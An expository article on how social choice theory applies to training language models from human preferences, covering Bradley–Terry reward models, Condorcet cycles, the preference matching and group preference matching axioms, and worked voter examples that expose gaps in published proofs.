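# Reproducing a group's distribution of preferences in an AI system's behaviour

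## How do a group's preferences become an AI system's behaviour?

A language model is a program that responds to text with text. Developers train it first on a very large body of writing and then on judgments of its answers from many people, who do not always agree. The trained model draws each answer at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. How far that distribution can reproduce those people's preferences, and whether it should, are questions for both machine learning and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision.

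Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual training methods treat the people who judge as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. This is reasonable when two people disagree about which of two summaries is more accurate. When people differ in their values, the same methods determine how much each side's preferences count, so Halpern and colleagues describe them as a form of preference aggregation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general claim that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

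### Responses, voters and lotteries

The text a user submits is the prompt. Each possible output is a response, which corresponds to a candidate in an election. Suppose the prompt is "Should the city centre ban cars?" Response y1 argues for the ban, y2 sets out both sides, and y3 argues against it.

A model builds a response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If a model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.7 and then stops with probability 0.9, the one-word response "Yes" has probability 0.63. The same calculation for every text up to some maximum length gives a list of probabilities that add up to one, which is a lottery over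 responses. Engineers call this lottery the model's policy and write it π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The lottery depends on the prompt, so the theory works with one fixed prompt, and mostly with a short list of responses y1, …, yn whose probabilities p1, …, pn add up to one.

The voters are the people whose preferences go into training, in practice mostly paid annotators, or labellers. A voter's ranking orders the responses from best to worst, so y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 describes someone who likes y1 best and y3 least. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and nine can be ranked in 362,880. The profile is the list of all voters' preferences, and it is complete when every voter ranks every response. A complete profile determines the pairwise share P(y ≻ y') for any two responses, which is the fraction of voters who prefer y to y', or equivalently the probability that a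 randomly chosen voter does. If nobody is indifferent, P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one.

Complete profiles are an idealisation. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that having a second labeller judge each comparison would effectively double the annotation cost, and they assume that in practice only one does. Under that assumption, developers have only scattered parts of a profile. The theory still starts from the complete profile because it defines what those parts are evidence of.

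### Rankings, winners and distributions

An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective result. Xiao and colleagues remark that economists in the tradition of Kenneth Arrow have mostly wanted that result to be a full ranking of the candidates, while political scientists have often wanted a single winner. The developer of a language model is mainly concerned with the model's distribution over responses at each prompt, which neither a ranking nor a winner determines. For example, the collective ranking y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3 fits a model that produces y2 99% of the time equally as well as one that produces y2 35% of the time, y1 33% and y3 32%.

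The fitting object is a probabilistic aggregation rule, which voting theorists also call a probabilistic social choice function. It is a function ρ that takes a profile and returns a lottery:

ρ(profile) = (p1, …, pn), with p1 + … + pn = 1.

A simple example is the rule that picks one voter at random and returns that voter's first choice. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) observe that a language model trained on a group's comparisons already fits the definition, because the training takes the group's preferences as input and produces a distribution over responses.

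Voting theorists have studied rules of this type for decades, but for a different use. An election decided by lottery involves a single draw, whereas a language model draws again each time someone submits the prompt. Over many users, a response with probability 0.2 therefore reaches about one in five. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that varying the answer to a controversial question may be fairer, because any one answer omits some relevant considerations.

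The choice of voting rule can matter as much as the choice of voters. Conitzer and colleagues apply three established voting methods to the same 23 ballots over candidates A, B and C. Borda count puts C first, instant runoff puts A first and ranked pairs puts B first.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to turn judgments into a lottery is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to its model GPT-3 in three steps, with about 40 contractors as labellers.

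In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses that labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers questions instead of continuing the text, and it already has a lottery (a probability distribution over possible responses) for every prompt.

*Reward model.* For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score r(y).

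What connects scores to comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response one score and sets

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))) = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.405 gives 0.6, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

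Training looks for the scores under which the recorded comparisons are most probable. If y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the one the labeller passed over, the comparison adds the logistic loss

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

to a total that the training makes as small as it can. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the two are level, and 2.13 when the preferred response trails by 2. Take a prompt with only two responses, where 60 percent of voters prefer y to y'. The total is then smallest when y leads by 0.405, which is exactly where the Bradley–Terry probability equals the pairwise share. With more responses, one score has to serve in several comparisons at once, and a perfect fit may not exist.

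Each entry in this total consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, without the labeller's identity. Three people who prefer y and two who prefer y' therefore produce the same entries as one person who chose y three times out of five. In this sense, the method treats disagreement as noise. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6 percent of the time. If every comparison had been equally contested, that figure would mean a split of about 84 to 16 on each one.

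*Policy optimisation.* In the last step, the language model, or policy, writes responses to further prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case). The reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model from the supervised step.

There is also a direct way to turn scores into a lottery, the softmax:

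p(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r(z)) over all responses z).

A softmax converts reward scores of 1, 0 and −1 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For any two responses y and y', p(y) / (p(y) + p(y')) then equals the Bradley–Terry probability that y beats y'. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat the reward model followed by a softmax as a probabilistic aggregation rule, which takes comparisons as input and outputs a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over responses. Policy optimisation instead trains the model to produce high-scoring responses, so the finished model's lottery may differ from this one.

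The analogy with an election is limited because labellers compare only a tiny sample of the responses a model could write, whereas all the candidates in an election are on the ballot before anyone votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model has to extrapolate to responses that nobody compared, prompts that nobody judged and people whom nobody asked. Ouyang and colleagues tested extrapolation to new people by dividing their labellers into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time and testing them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6 percent accuracy, against 72.4 percent for the labellers they had trained on. The loss is slight, but all five groups came from one team that OpenAI had selected with a screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the public at large. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have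 aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

RLHF is now only part of this later training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. He credits RLHF largely with shaping style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day, and the model could reply briskly or warmly. There is no verifiable answer to which reply is better, and a group of labellers could easily disagree.

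### Condorcet winners and cycles

Much of voting theory starts from majorities between two candidates at a time. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in pairwise comparisons. In terms of pairwise shares, this means a response y for which P(y ≻ y') is above 0.5 for every other response y'.

Some profiles have none. Let three voters hold the rankings

- y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3
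- y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1
- y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2

Two of the three voters prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. Each voter is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop called a Condorcet cycle, each with a pairwise share of 2/3. No Bradley–Terry scores can represent this cycle, because y1 would need a higher score than y2, y2 a higher score than y3, and y3 a higher score than y1. The 23 ballots of Conitzer and colleagues also contain a cycle, which helps to explain why reasonable methods give different results on them.

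Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with only three labellers, the probability of a preference cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. When three responses form a cycle and have equal support, a rule that must name a single winner has to favour one of them, while a lottery can give each a probability of 1/3.

### Five voters

Problems can also arise in less extreme cases, without a cycle. Suppose five people rank the three responses about cars in the city centre as follows.

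| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | y1 (for the ban) | y2 (both sides) | y3 (against) |
| 2 | y3 (against) | y2 (both sides) | y1 (for the ban) |
| 1 | y2 (both sides) | y1 (for the ban) | y3 (against) |

The next table gives the pairwise shares, which are the fractions of voters who prefer the row's response to the column's. The last column gives the fraction who rank the row's response first.

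| | over y1 | over y2 | over y3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| y2 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| y3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |

The majority preferences form a consistent order, with y2 above y1 and y1 above y3. So y2 is the Condorcet winner, although only one voter ranks it first, fewer than for either of the others. It wins because the other four voters all rank it second. First-choice counts and pairwise majorities also differ on y1 and y3, which have equally many first choices although three voters in five prefer y1. The group is also more divided than OpenAI's labellers were. In a large population with the same proportions, two people picked at random would agree on a given pair 52 percent of the time.

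It is not obvious which lottery over responses reproduces these five people's preferences. A model that always produced y2 would give the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, but four of the five people would never get their favourite. A model that produced each response as often as people rank it first, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, would produce y2 least often, despite those majorities. Another option is preference matching, which requires the odds between any two responses to match the split between the people who prefer each one, though there may be no lottery that meets this requirement.

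## When can response probabilities match every pairwise comparison?

With only two responses, a lottery can always match the voters' comparisons. Xiao and colleagues consider three voters who prefer y1 and two who prefer y2, so the pairwise share P(y1 ≻ y2) is 0.6. They propose that the model produce y1 with probability 0.6 and y2 with probability 0.4. A model that always produced y1 would follow the majority but ignore the other two voters, which Xiao and colleagues regard as a fairness problem.

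The idea comes from an earlier paper with the same lead author. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a split of 51 to 49. If training only maximises the average reward, the best policy is to produce the majority's response every time, however small its lead in score. The paper's remedy is to add a term to policy optimisation. It illustrates why proportions matter with a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which may decide differently if its customers split 90 to 10 than if they split 20 to 80. The majority also changes between those two cases, which weakens the example. Comparing 90 to 10 with 51 to 49 would isolate the effect of the proportions better, because the majority would stay the same.

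### The requirement and the Bradley–Terry model

With three or more responses, each probability has to fit several comparisons at once. The preference matching axiom of Xiao and colleagues covers the cases where this is possible. If there is a lottery p* such that

p*(y) / (p*(y) + p*(y')) = P(y ≻ y') for every two responses y and y',

then the aggregation rule must return p*. The left side is the probability of y among only those draws that produce either y or y'. (The printed axiom sets the ratio p*(y) : p*(y') equal to the pairwise share. In the case of the five voters above that ratio is 1.5 and the share is 0.6, so the formula given here, which the proofs also use, must be the intended one.)

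Xiao and colleagues prove that a matching lottery exists if and only if the pairwise shares fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. For one direction, suppose a matching lottery p* exists, and give each response y the score r(y) = log p*(y). Then exp(r(y)) = p*(y), so the Bradley–Terry probability that y beats y' is p*(y) / (p*(y) + p*(y')). By assumption this equals the pairwise share, so the scores fit the shares exactly.

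Conversely, suppose that some scores r fit the pairwise shares, and let p be their softmax. Then p(y) / (p(y) + p(y')) equals the Bradley–Terry probability that y beats y', because the softmax's common total cancels. This probability equals the pairwise share, so p is a matching lottery.

The first half of the proof takes the logarithm of each probability, which works only if every probability is above zero. Suppose five voters all rank y3 last and split three to two between y1 and y2. The lottery (0.6, 0.4, 0) matches all three pairwise shares, but no finite scores do, because y3 would need a score of minus infinity. The theorem therefore holds as stated only when voters are not unanimous about any pair of responses.

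The formula is much older than language models. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a "choice axiom" for probabilistic choices from a menu of options. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives an equivalent condition called odds independence: the odds of choosing a over b do not change when other options are added to the menu. Luce proved that positive choice probabilities satisfy his axiom exactly when they are a softmax of some scores. He assumed that choices behave this way, whereas Xiao and colleagues require a model's output to satisfy the same equation.

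### The odds test

There is a way to check whether a matching lottery exists without searching for scores. Let the odds of y over y' be P(y ≻ y') / P(y' ≻ y), the number of voters who prefer y for each voter who prefers y'. Under a matching lottery, these odds equal p*(y) / p*(y'). For three responses, multiplying two of these ratios gives

(p*(y1) / p*(y2)) × (p*(y2) / p*(y3)) = p*(y1) / p*(y3),

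because p*(y2) cancels. The pairwise shares must therefore satisfy

odds of y1 over y2 × odds of y2 over y3 = odds of y1 over y3.

Passing this test is also enough for a lottery to match all three comparisons. We can build one by giving y3 a weight of 1 and giving y1 and y2 weights equal to their odds over y3. These weights match both comparisons with y3, and passing the test ensures that they also match the one between y1 and y2. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into a lottery.

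A group of 280 voters with the following rankings passes.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 | 84 |
| y1 ≻ y3 ≻ y2 | 56 |
| y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3 | 60 |
| y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 | 24 |
| y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 | 35 |
| y3 ≻ y2 ≻ y1 | 21 |

Here 175 voters prefer y1 to y2 and 105 prefer y2 to y1, so the odds of y1 over y2 are 5/3. The odds of y2 over y3 are 168 to 112, or 1.5, and the odds of y1 over y3 are 200 to 80, or 2.5. Since 5/3 × 1.5 = 2.5, a matching lottery exists. Its weights are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 5, so the lottery is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Between y1 and y2, it gives y1 a share of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, which matches the 175 of 280 voters who prefer y1.

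The Condorcet cycle fails by a wide margin. Each of its majorities is two to one, so the odds of y1 over y2 and of y2 over y3 are both 2. Their product is 4, but the odds of y1 over y3 are 0.5.

No lottery can match every pairwise comparison for the five voters with views on cars in the city centre either, although their majority preferences form the consistent order y2, y1, y3. The odds of y2 over y1 are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and so are the odds of y1 over y3. A lottery that matches both comparisons must have odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for y2 over y3, but the voters' odds are 1.5. This lottery gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21. Among draws of y2 or y3, it produces y2 69 percent of the time, while only 60 percent of the voters prefer y2 to y3.

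This failure depends little on the particular rankings. In a group of five, the odds between two responses can only be 1/4, 2/3, 3/2 or 4, unless all five agree. No product of two of these numbers is on the list, so a group of five can pass the test on three responses only if it is unanimous on at least one pair.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the test to Luce and Patrick Suppes, who called it the product rule in 1965. In their form, a cycle must be equally probable in both directions:

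P(y1 ≻ y2) × P(y2 ≻ y3) × P(y3 ≻ y1) = P(y1 ≻ y3) × P(y3 ≻ y2) × P(y2 ≻ y1).

For the 280 voters, both sides are 0.107. For the five voters, the left side is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144.

For longer lists, *The Bradley-Terry condition is $L_1$-testable* (Georgakopoulos and Tyros, 2016) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if every set of three responses passes the three-response test. Checking only the sets that contain one particular response is enough, which for ten responses means 36 of the 120 sets. The number of conditions grows quickly because lengthening the list adds more pairwise shares than free probabilities. Ten responses have 45 pairwise shares, but a lottery over them has only nine probabilities that can vary freely.

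Georgakopoulos and Tyros also cover cases where the product rule nearly holds. If its two sides differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε in every set containing the fixed response, then some scores reproduce every pairwise share to within the same factor. For the five voters, the two sides differ by a factor of 1.5, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. However, the test would pass if a single pairwise share changed. If the group were evenly split between y1 and y2 instead of 60 to 40 in favour of y2, the odds would be 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Under the preference matching axiom, small and large failures count the same.

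### A test on real votes

In real comparisons, the product rule tends to fail between closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model works well for unrelated models but underestimates how one-sided the votes are between close relatives. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3 percent.

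Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect by multiplying the predicted log-odds by a factor for each type of relationship, with the factor for unrelated models set to 1. The factor was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70 percent to 76 percent. Choice theorists had expected this pattern since the 1960s. Two nearly identical options differ in only a few details, so people can easily agree on which is better, while comparisons between very different options depend more on taste.

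The finding is relevant to preference matching because a language model can also write many near-copies of the same response. But Chatbot Arena compares whole models over many prompts, while a reward model scores responses to a given prompt, and Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that the finding extends to reward models. They also cannot tell how much of the effect comes from similarity itself and how much from differences among the voters. An effect of this size would change the probabilities of similar responses, but not necessarily their order. In the Arena data, correcting for it barely changed the ranking of the models.

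### Equally placed responses

When the odds test fails, the preference matching axiom imposes no requirement. For the five voters, a rule can satisfy it whether the model always produces y2 or never does. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a second axiom, preference equivalence, which applies to every profile. Roughly, it requires two responses with equal support to have equal probability. In the Condorcet cycle, each response is first on one ballot, second on another and third on the remaining one, so each should have probability 1/3.

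The published definition does not quite express this idea. Under it, two profiles are equivalent if some one-to-one relabelling of the responses turns one into the other, and two responses are equally preferred if exchanging them on every ballot produces a profile equivalent to the original. But exchanging two responses is itself a one-to-one relabelling, so the new profile is always equivalent to the old one. Read literally, the axiom would require equal probabilities for all responses in every profile. In the opening example, where three voters prefer y1 and two prefer y2, it would require 50/50, which contradicts preference matching.

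One workable reading comes from computational voting theory, where *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) groups alternatives into "orbits". Two responses belong to the same orbit if relabelling the responses can turn one into the other and leave the profile unchanged, apart from the order of the voters. Under this condition, responses in the same orbit must have equal probability.

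For the Condorcet cycle, the relabelling that works is a cyclic shift, which replaces y1 with y2, y2 with y3, and y3 with y1.

| Original ballot | After the cyclic shift | After swapping y1 and y2 |
|---|---|---|
| y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 | y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 | y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3 |
| y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 | y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 | y1 ≻ y3 ≻ y2 |
| y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 | y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 | y3 ≻ y2 ≻ y1 |

The cyclic shift produces the same three ballots in a different order, so all three responses belong to one orbit. Swapping y1 and y2 produces three ballots that nobody cast and reverses the majority cycle. Xiao and colleagues use this swap to illustrate their axiom, but under the workable reading it proves nothing about y1 and y2. They are still right that each response should have probability 1/3, because the cyclic shift supports that conclusion.

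On this reading, preference equivalence follows from anonymity and neutrality, two standard fairness conditions that *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) defines for rules that return lotteries. Anonymity means that a rule treats voters equally, so reordering the ballots does not change the lottery. Neutrality means that it treats responses equally, so relabelling the responses on every ballot relabels the probabilities in the same way.

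Suppose a relabelling takes y to y' and changes only the order of the ballots. By neutrality, the probability of y in the original profile equals the probability of y' in the relabelled one. By anonymity, y' has the same probability in both profiles. So y and y' have equal probability in the original profile. Any anonymous and neutral rule therefore satisfies preference equivalence, so preference equivalence is a weak requirement.

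It does not help with the five voters either. Only one of them has the ranking y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3, so a relabelling that preserves the profile must leave that ballot, and therefore every response, unchanged. Without this voter, swapping y1 and y3 would exchange the two remaining pairs of ballots, so those two responses would need equal probability, while the probability of y2 would remain open. All three comparisons would also be evenly split, which passes the odds test. Preference matching would then require a probability of 1/3 for each response, although none of the four remaining voters ranks y2 first.

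### How often do cycles occur?

A Condorcet cycle always rules out a matching lottery, so preference matching fails at least as often as cycles occur. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, estimate the probability of a cycle among three responses by randomly drawing the proportion of voters who hold each of the six possible rankings. About 6 percent of the draws contain a cycle.

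The probability rises quickly with more responses. Liu and colleagues assume that at least three labellers each rank all n responses without ties, and that each labeller's ranking is an independent random draw. If every ranking is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture, the probability of at least one cycle is

at least 1 − c1 · exp(−c2 · n),

where c1 and c2 are positive constants that do not depend on the number of labellers.

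A calculation for three labellers shows why the probability approaches one so fast. On any three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of ballots (5.6 percent) form a cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate sets of three, and under impartial culture the rankings in different sets are independent. The chance that at least one set contains a cycle is therefore 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44 percent. With 300 responses, it is above 99 percent. These figures leave out cycles that span different sets.

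Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight. A labeller's first choice is drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight, the second is drawn in the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give exactly the proportions of the 280 voters above. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

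Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. In the Luce model, the probability that a randomly drawn labeller prefers y to y' is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Impartial culture is the special case with equal weights. Under both assumptions, the population as a whole has a matching lottery, and cycles arise because a limited number of labellers represents the population imperfectly. If the list of responses is fixed and all the weights differ, adding labellers makes cycles disappear. Under impartial culture, cycles persist as labellers are added, but the majorities behind them become very narrow. A single cycle among 300 responses also counts as a full failure, even if the shares for all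 the other responses fit almost perfectly.

The cycle figures understate the problem in another respect, because a group without a cycle can still lack a matching lottery. Liu and colleagues require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response a majority prefers. They prove that, when there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no cycle. The five voters meet this standard with scores of 2 for y2, 1 for y1 and 0 for y3, but they have no matching lottery. The same is true of about 94 percent of random mixtures of the six rankings. These mixtures have no cycle, but randomly drawn proportions have zero probability of satisfying the odds test, which is an exact equation. For such groups, Xiao and colleagues propose a third axiom, group preference matching, which calls for averaging the matching lotteries of subgroups.

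## What does it mean to reproduce the whole group's distribution?

A group without a matching lottery may still consist of subgroups that each have one. Group preference matching, the third axiom of Xiao and colleagues, relies on this. It applies to complete profiles and has three steps.

1. Divide the voters into subgroups so that the pairwise shares within each subgroup fit a Bradley–Terry model.
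2. Find the matching lottery of each subgroup.
3. Average these lotteries, weighting each by its subgroup's share of the voters.

If the subgroups U1, …, UK have the matching lotteries p*1, …, p*K, and |U| is the number of voters in the whole group, the result is

p*(y) = (|U1| / |U|) × p*1(y) + … + (|UK| / |U|) × p*K(y).

The 280 voters above have the matching lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If 120 voters with the matching lottery (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) join them, the combined group of 400 narrowly fails the odds test, because the odds of y1 over y2 and of y2 over y3 multiply to 1.40, while the odds of y1 over y3 are 1.35. Preference matching therefore imposes no requirement for this group. Group preference matching gives the first lottery a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, which produces (0.41, 0.27, 0.32).

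Xiao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the Condorcet cycle. They put the voter with the ranking y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 in one subgroup and the other two voters in another. Everyone in the first subgroup likes y1 best and nobody in the second does, so y1 gets a probability of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. The same method gives each of the other two responses a probability of 1/3.

The answer is reasonable, but the second subgroup has no matching lottery. Its voters have the rankings y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 and y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2. Both prefer y3 to y1, so y1 would need probability 0. They split evenly between y1 and y2, and between y2 and y3, so y2 and y3 would also need probability 0, but the three probabilities must sum to 1. The example works if each of the three voters forms a separate subgroup whose lottery gives probability 1 to that voter's favourite. The average is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

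### Turning one ranking into a lottery

Xiao and colleagues also use one-voter subgroups to prove that a suitable division always exists. They put each voter in a separate subgroup, and then need only show that a single strict ranking fits a Bradley–Terry model.

Strictly speaking, it doesn't. A voter with the ranking y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 prefers y1 to each of the others with a pairwise share of 1, which forces the probabilities of y2 and y3 to 0. The formula for the comparison between y2 and y3 then becomes 0/0. The proof gets around this by approximation. It supposes that each response beats the next one down with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. Each response then has c = ε / (1 − ε) times the probability of the one above it. The probabilities form a geometric sequence, and for n responses the one in position i has probability

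p(i) = c^(i − 1) × (1 − c) / (1 − c^n).

As ε approaches 0, so does c, and all the probability moves to the voter's first choice. The next table gives this lottery for one voter and the average for the five voters with views on cars in the city centre.

| ε | One voter: first, second, third choice | Five voters: y1, y2, y3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.36 |
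| 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.40, 0.21, 0.40 |
| Limit at 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

In the limit, the group's lottery gives each option a probability equal to its share of first choices. Xiao and colleagues also propose these shares as a practical estimate. Random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and returns that voter's favourite, gives the same lottery.

The intermediate rows have little meaning of their own. We can't tell from a ranking how often the voter would choose differently, so the analyst has to choose ε. Only the limit agrees with the voter's stated preferences, and it would be the same if each neighbouring pair had its own ε, as long as every ε went to 0.

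### Does the division into subgroups matter?

A group can usually be divided in several ways, and the axiom refers to "the" group preference matching distribution. Xiao and colleagues therefore need a second theorem, which claims that every permissible division leads to the same lottery. Its proof, in the version of June 2025, starts from the assumption that a subgroup's matching lottery is the average of its members' lotteries:

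p*(subgroup of m voters) = (p*1 + … + p*m) / m.

If this were true, the theorem would follow immediately, because averaging the subgroups, weighted by size, would give the same result as averaging all the individual voters, however the voters were divided.

Two voters are enough to check the assumption. One ranks y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 and the other ranks y3 ≻ y2 ≻ y1. If we treat them as one group, they split evenly on every pair, so all pairwise shares are 1/2. Equal scores fit these shares perfectly and give the lottery (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If we treat each voter as a separate group, the lotteries are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which average to (1/2, 0, 1/2). Both divisions satisfy the definition but give different results, so the theorem is false as stated.

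The assumption does not account for the fact that pairwise shares do not show who voted for what. Two people with opposite rankings have the same pairwise shares as two people who toss a coin for every comparison. The limit does not cause this problem. With ε = 0.1, the two separate voters average to (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), and no value of ε below one half produces three equal probabilities.

For the five voters, the division determines whether the balanced answer y2 is the least or the most probable.

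| Division of the five voters | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone separate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| One supporter and one opponent of the ban together, the other three separate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both supporters and both opponents together, the fifth voter separate | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the four voters who disagree about the ban split evenly on every pair, so their matching lottery is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the fifth voter adds 0.2 to the probability of y2.

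Always using as few subgroups as possible would make the definition agree with preference matching whenever the whole group has a matching lottery, because the whole group would then count as one subgroup, but it wouldn't settle the case of the five voters. The last row of the table uses two subgroups, but so does a division that puts the fifth voter with the two supporters of the ban. Those three voters have the matching lottery (2/3, 1/3, 0), the two opponents have (0, 0, 1), and the weighted average is again (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

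Gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries to influence an election, is a similar problem. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) studies rules that combine rankings in two stages. Such a rule first produces a joint ranking for each block of voters. It then replaces each voter's ranking with their block's and combines the results. A rule has "representative consistency" if the outcome never depends on how the voters are divided into blocks.

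The Borda count, which ranks candidates by their support across all pairwise comparisons, lacks this property. In one of Mori's examples, one voter ranks x above everything else, another ranks y above everything else, and a third is indifferent. Borda ties x and y. But if the indifferent voter is put in a block with the voter who favours x, the block's joint ranking has x on top and counts twice, so x wins.

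Mori proves that no rule for rankings can satisfy representative consistency, anonymity, neutrality and the weak Pareto condition together when there are at least four alternatives and an unlimited supply of possible voters. The weak Pareto condition requires the collective ranking to follow any strict preference that all voters share.

This impossibility applies to rankings, and lotteries can avoid it. If each voter contributes a lottery and the rule averages them, replacing each lottery in a block with the block's average does not change the overall average. Mori traces this property of averages, called decomposability, to characterisations of the mean by Kolmogorov and Nagumo in 1930. First-choice shares have this property, but matching lotteries lack it, even though the uniqueness proof assumes it.

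### Where the two axioms conflict

The definition becomes precise if every voter always forms a separate subgroup. Group preference matching then requires each option's probability to equal its share of first choices, and these shares exist and are unique for every complete profile of strict rankings. But under this reading, no rule can satisfy both group preference matching and preference matching on all profiles. For the two voters with opposite rankings, preference matching requires (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), while group preference matching requires (1/2, 0, 1/2).

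The two axioms conflict because they extend the two-response case differently. If a model can only produce y1 or y2, both axioms give each response its pairwise share. When y3 is added, preference matching keeps the odds between y1 and y2 the same, while first-choice shares are based on each voter's favourite among all three responses. Three of the five voters prefer y2 to y1, so preference matching keeps the odds at 3 to 2 in favour of y2. But two of those three like y3 best, so under first-choice shares they count towards y3, and the model produces y1 twice as often as y2.

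Each extension has a drawback. First-choice shares ignore second choices, so y2 would get probability 0 even if the two opposed voters, who both rank it second, liked it almost as much as their favourites. Preference matching raises y2's probability for those second places, but it would raise it just as much if both voters barely preferred y2 to their last choice, because rankings don't show how strongly voters prefer one option to another.

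The conflict disappears when there are only two responses. A voter's first choice is then also their answer to the only comparison, so the first-choice share equals the pairwise share. Dividing the group into subgroups doesn't matter either, because the size-weighted average of the subgroups' shares is the whole group's share. The uniqueness theorem therefore holds for two responses, which is the case Xiao and colleagues start with.

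With more responses, the axioms agree if the voters' rankings follow the Luce model described above, also called the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top in proportion to the responses' weights w(y). For three responses,

P(y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3) = w(y1) / (w(y1) + w(y2) + w(y3)) × w(y2) / (w(y2) + w(y3)).

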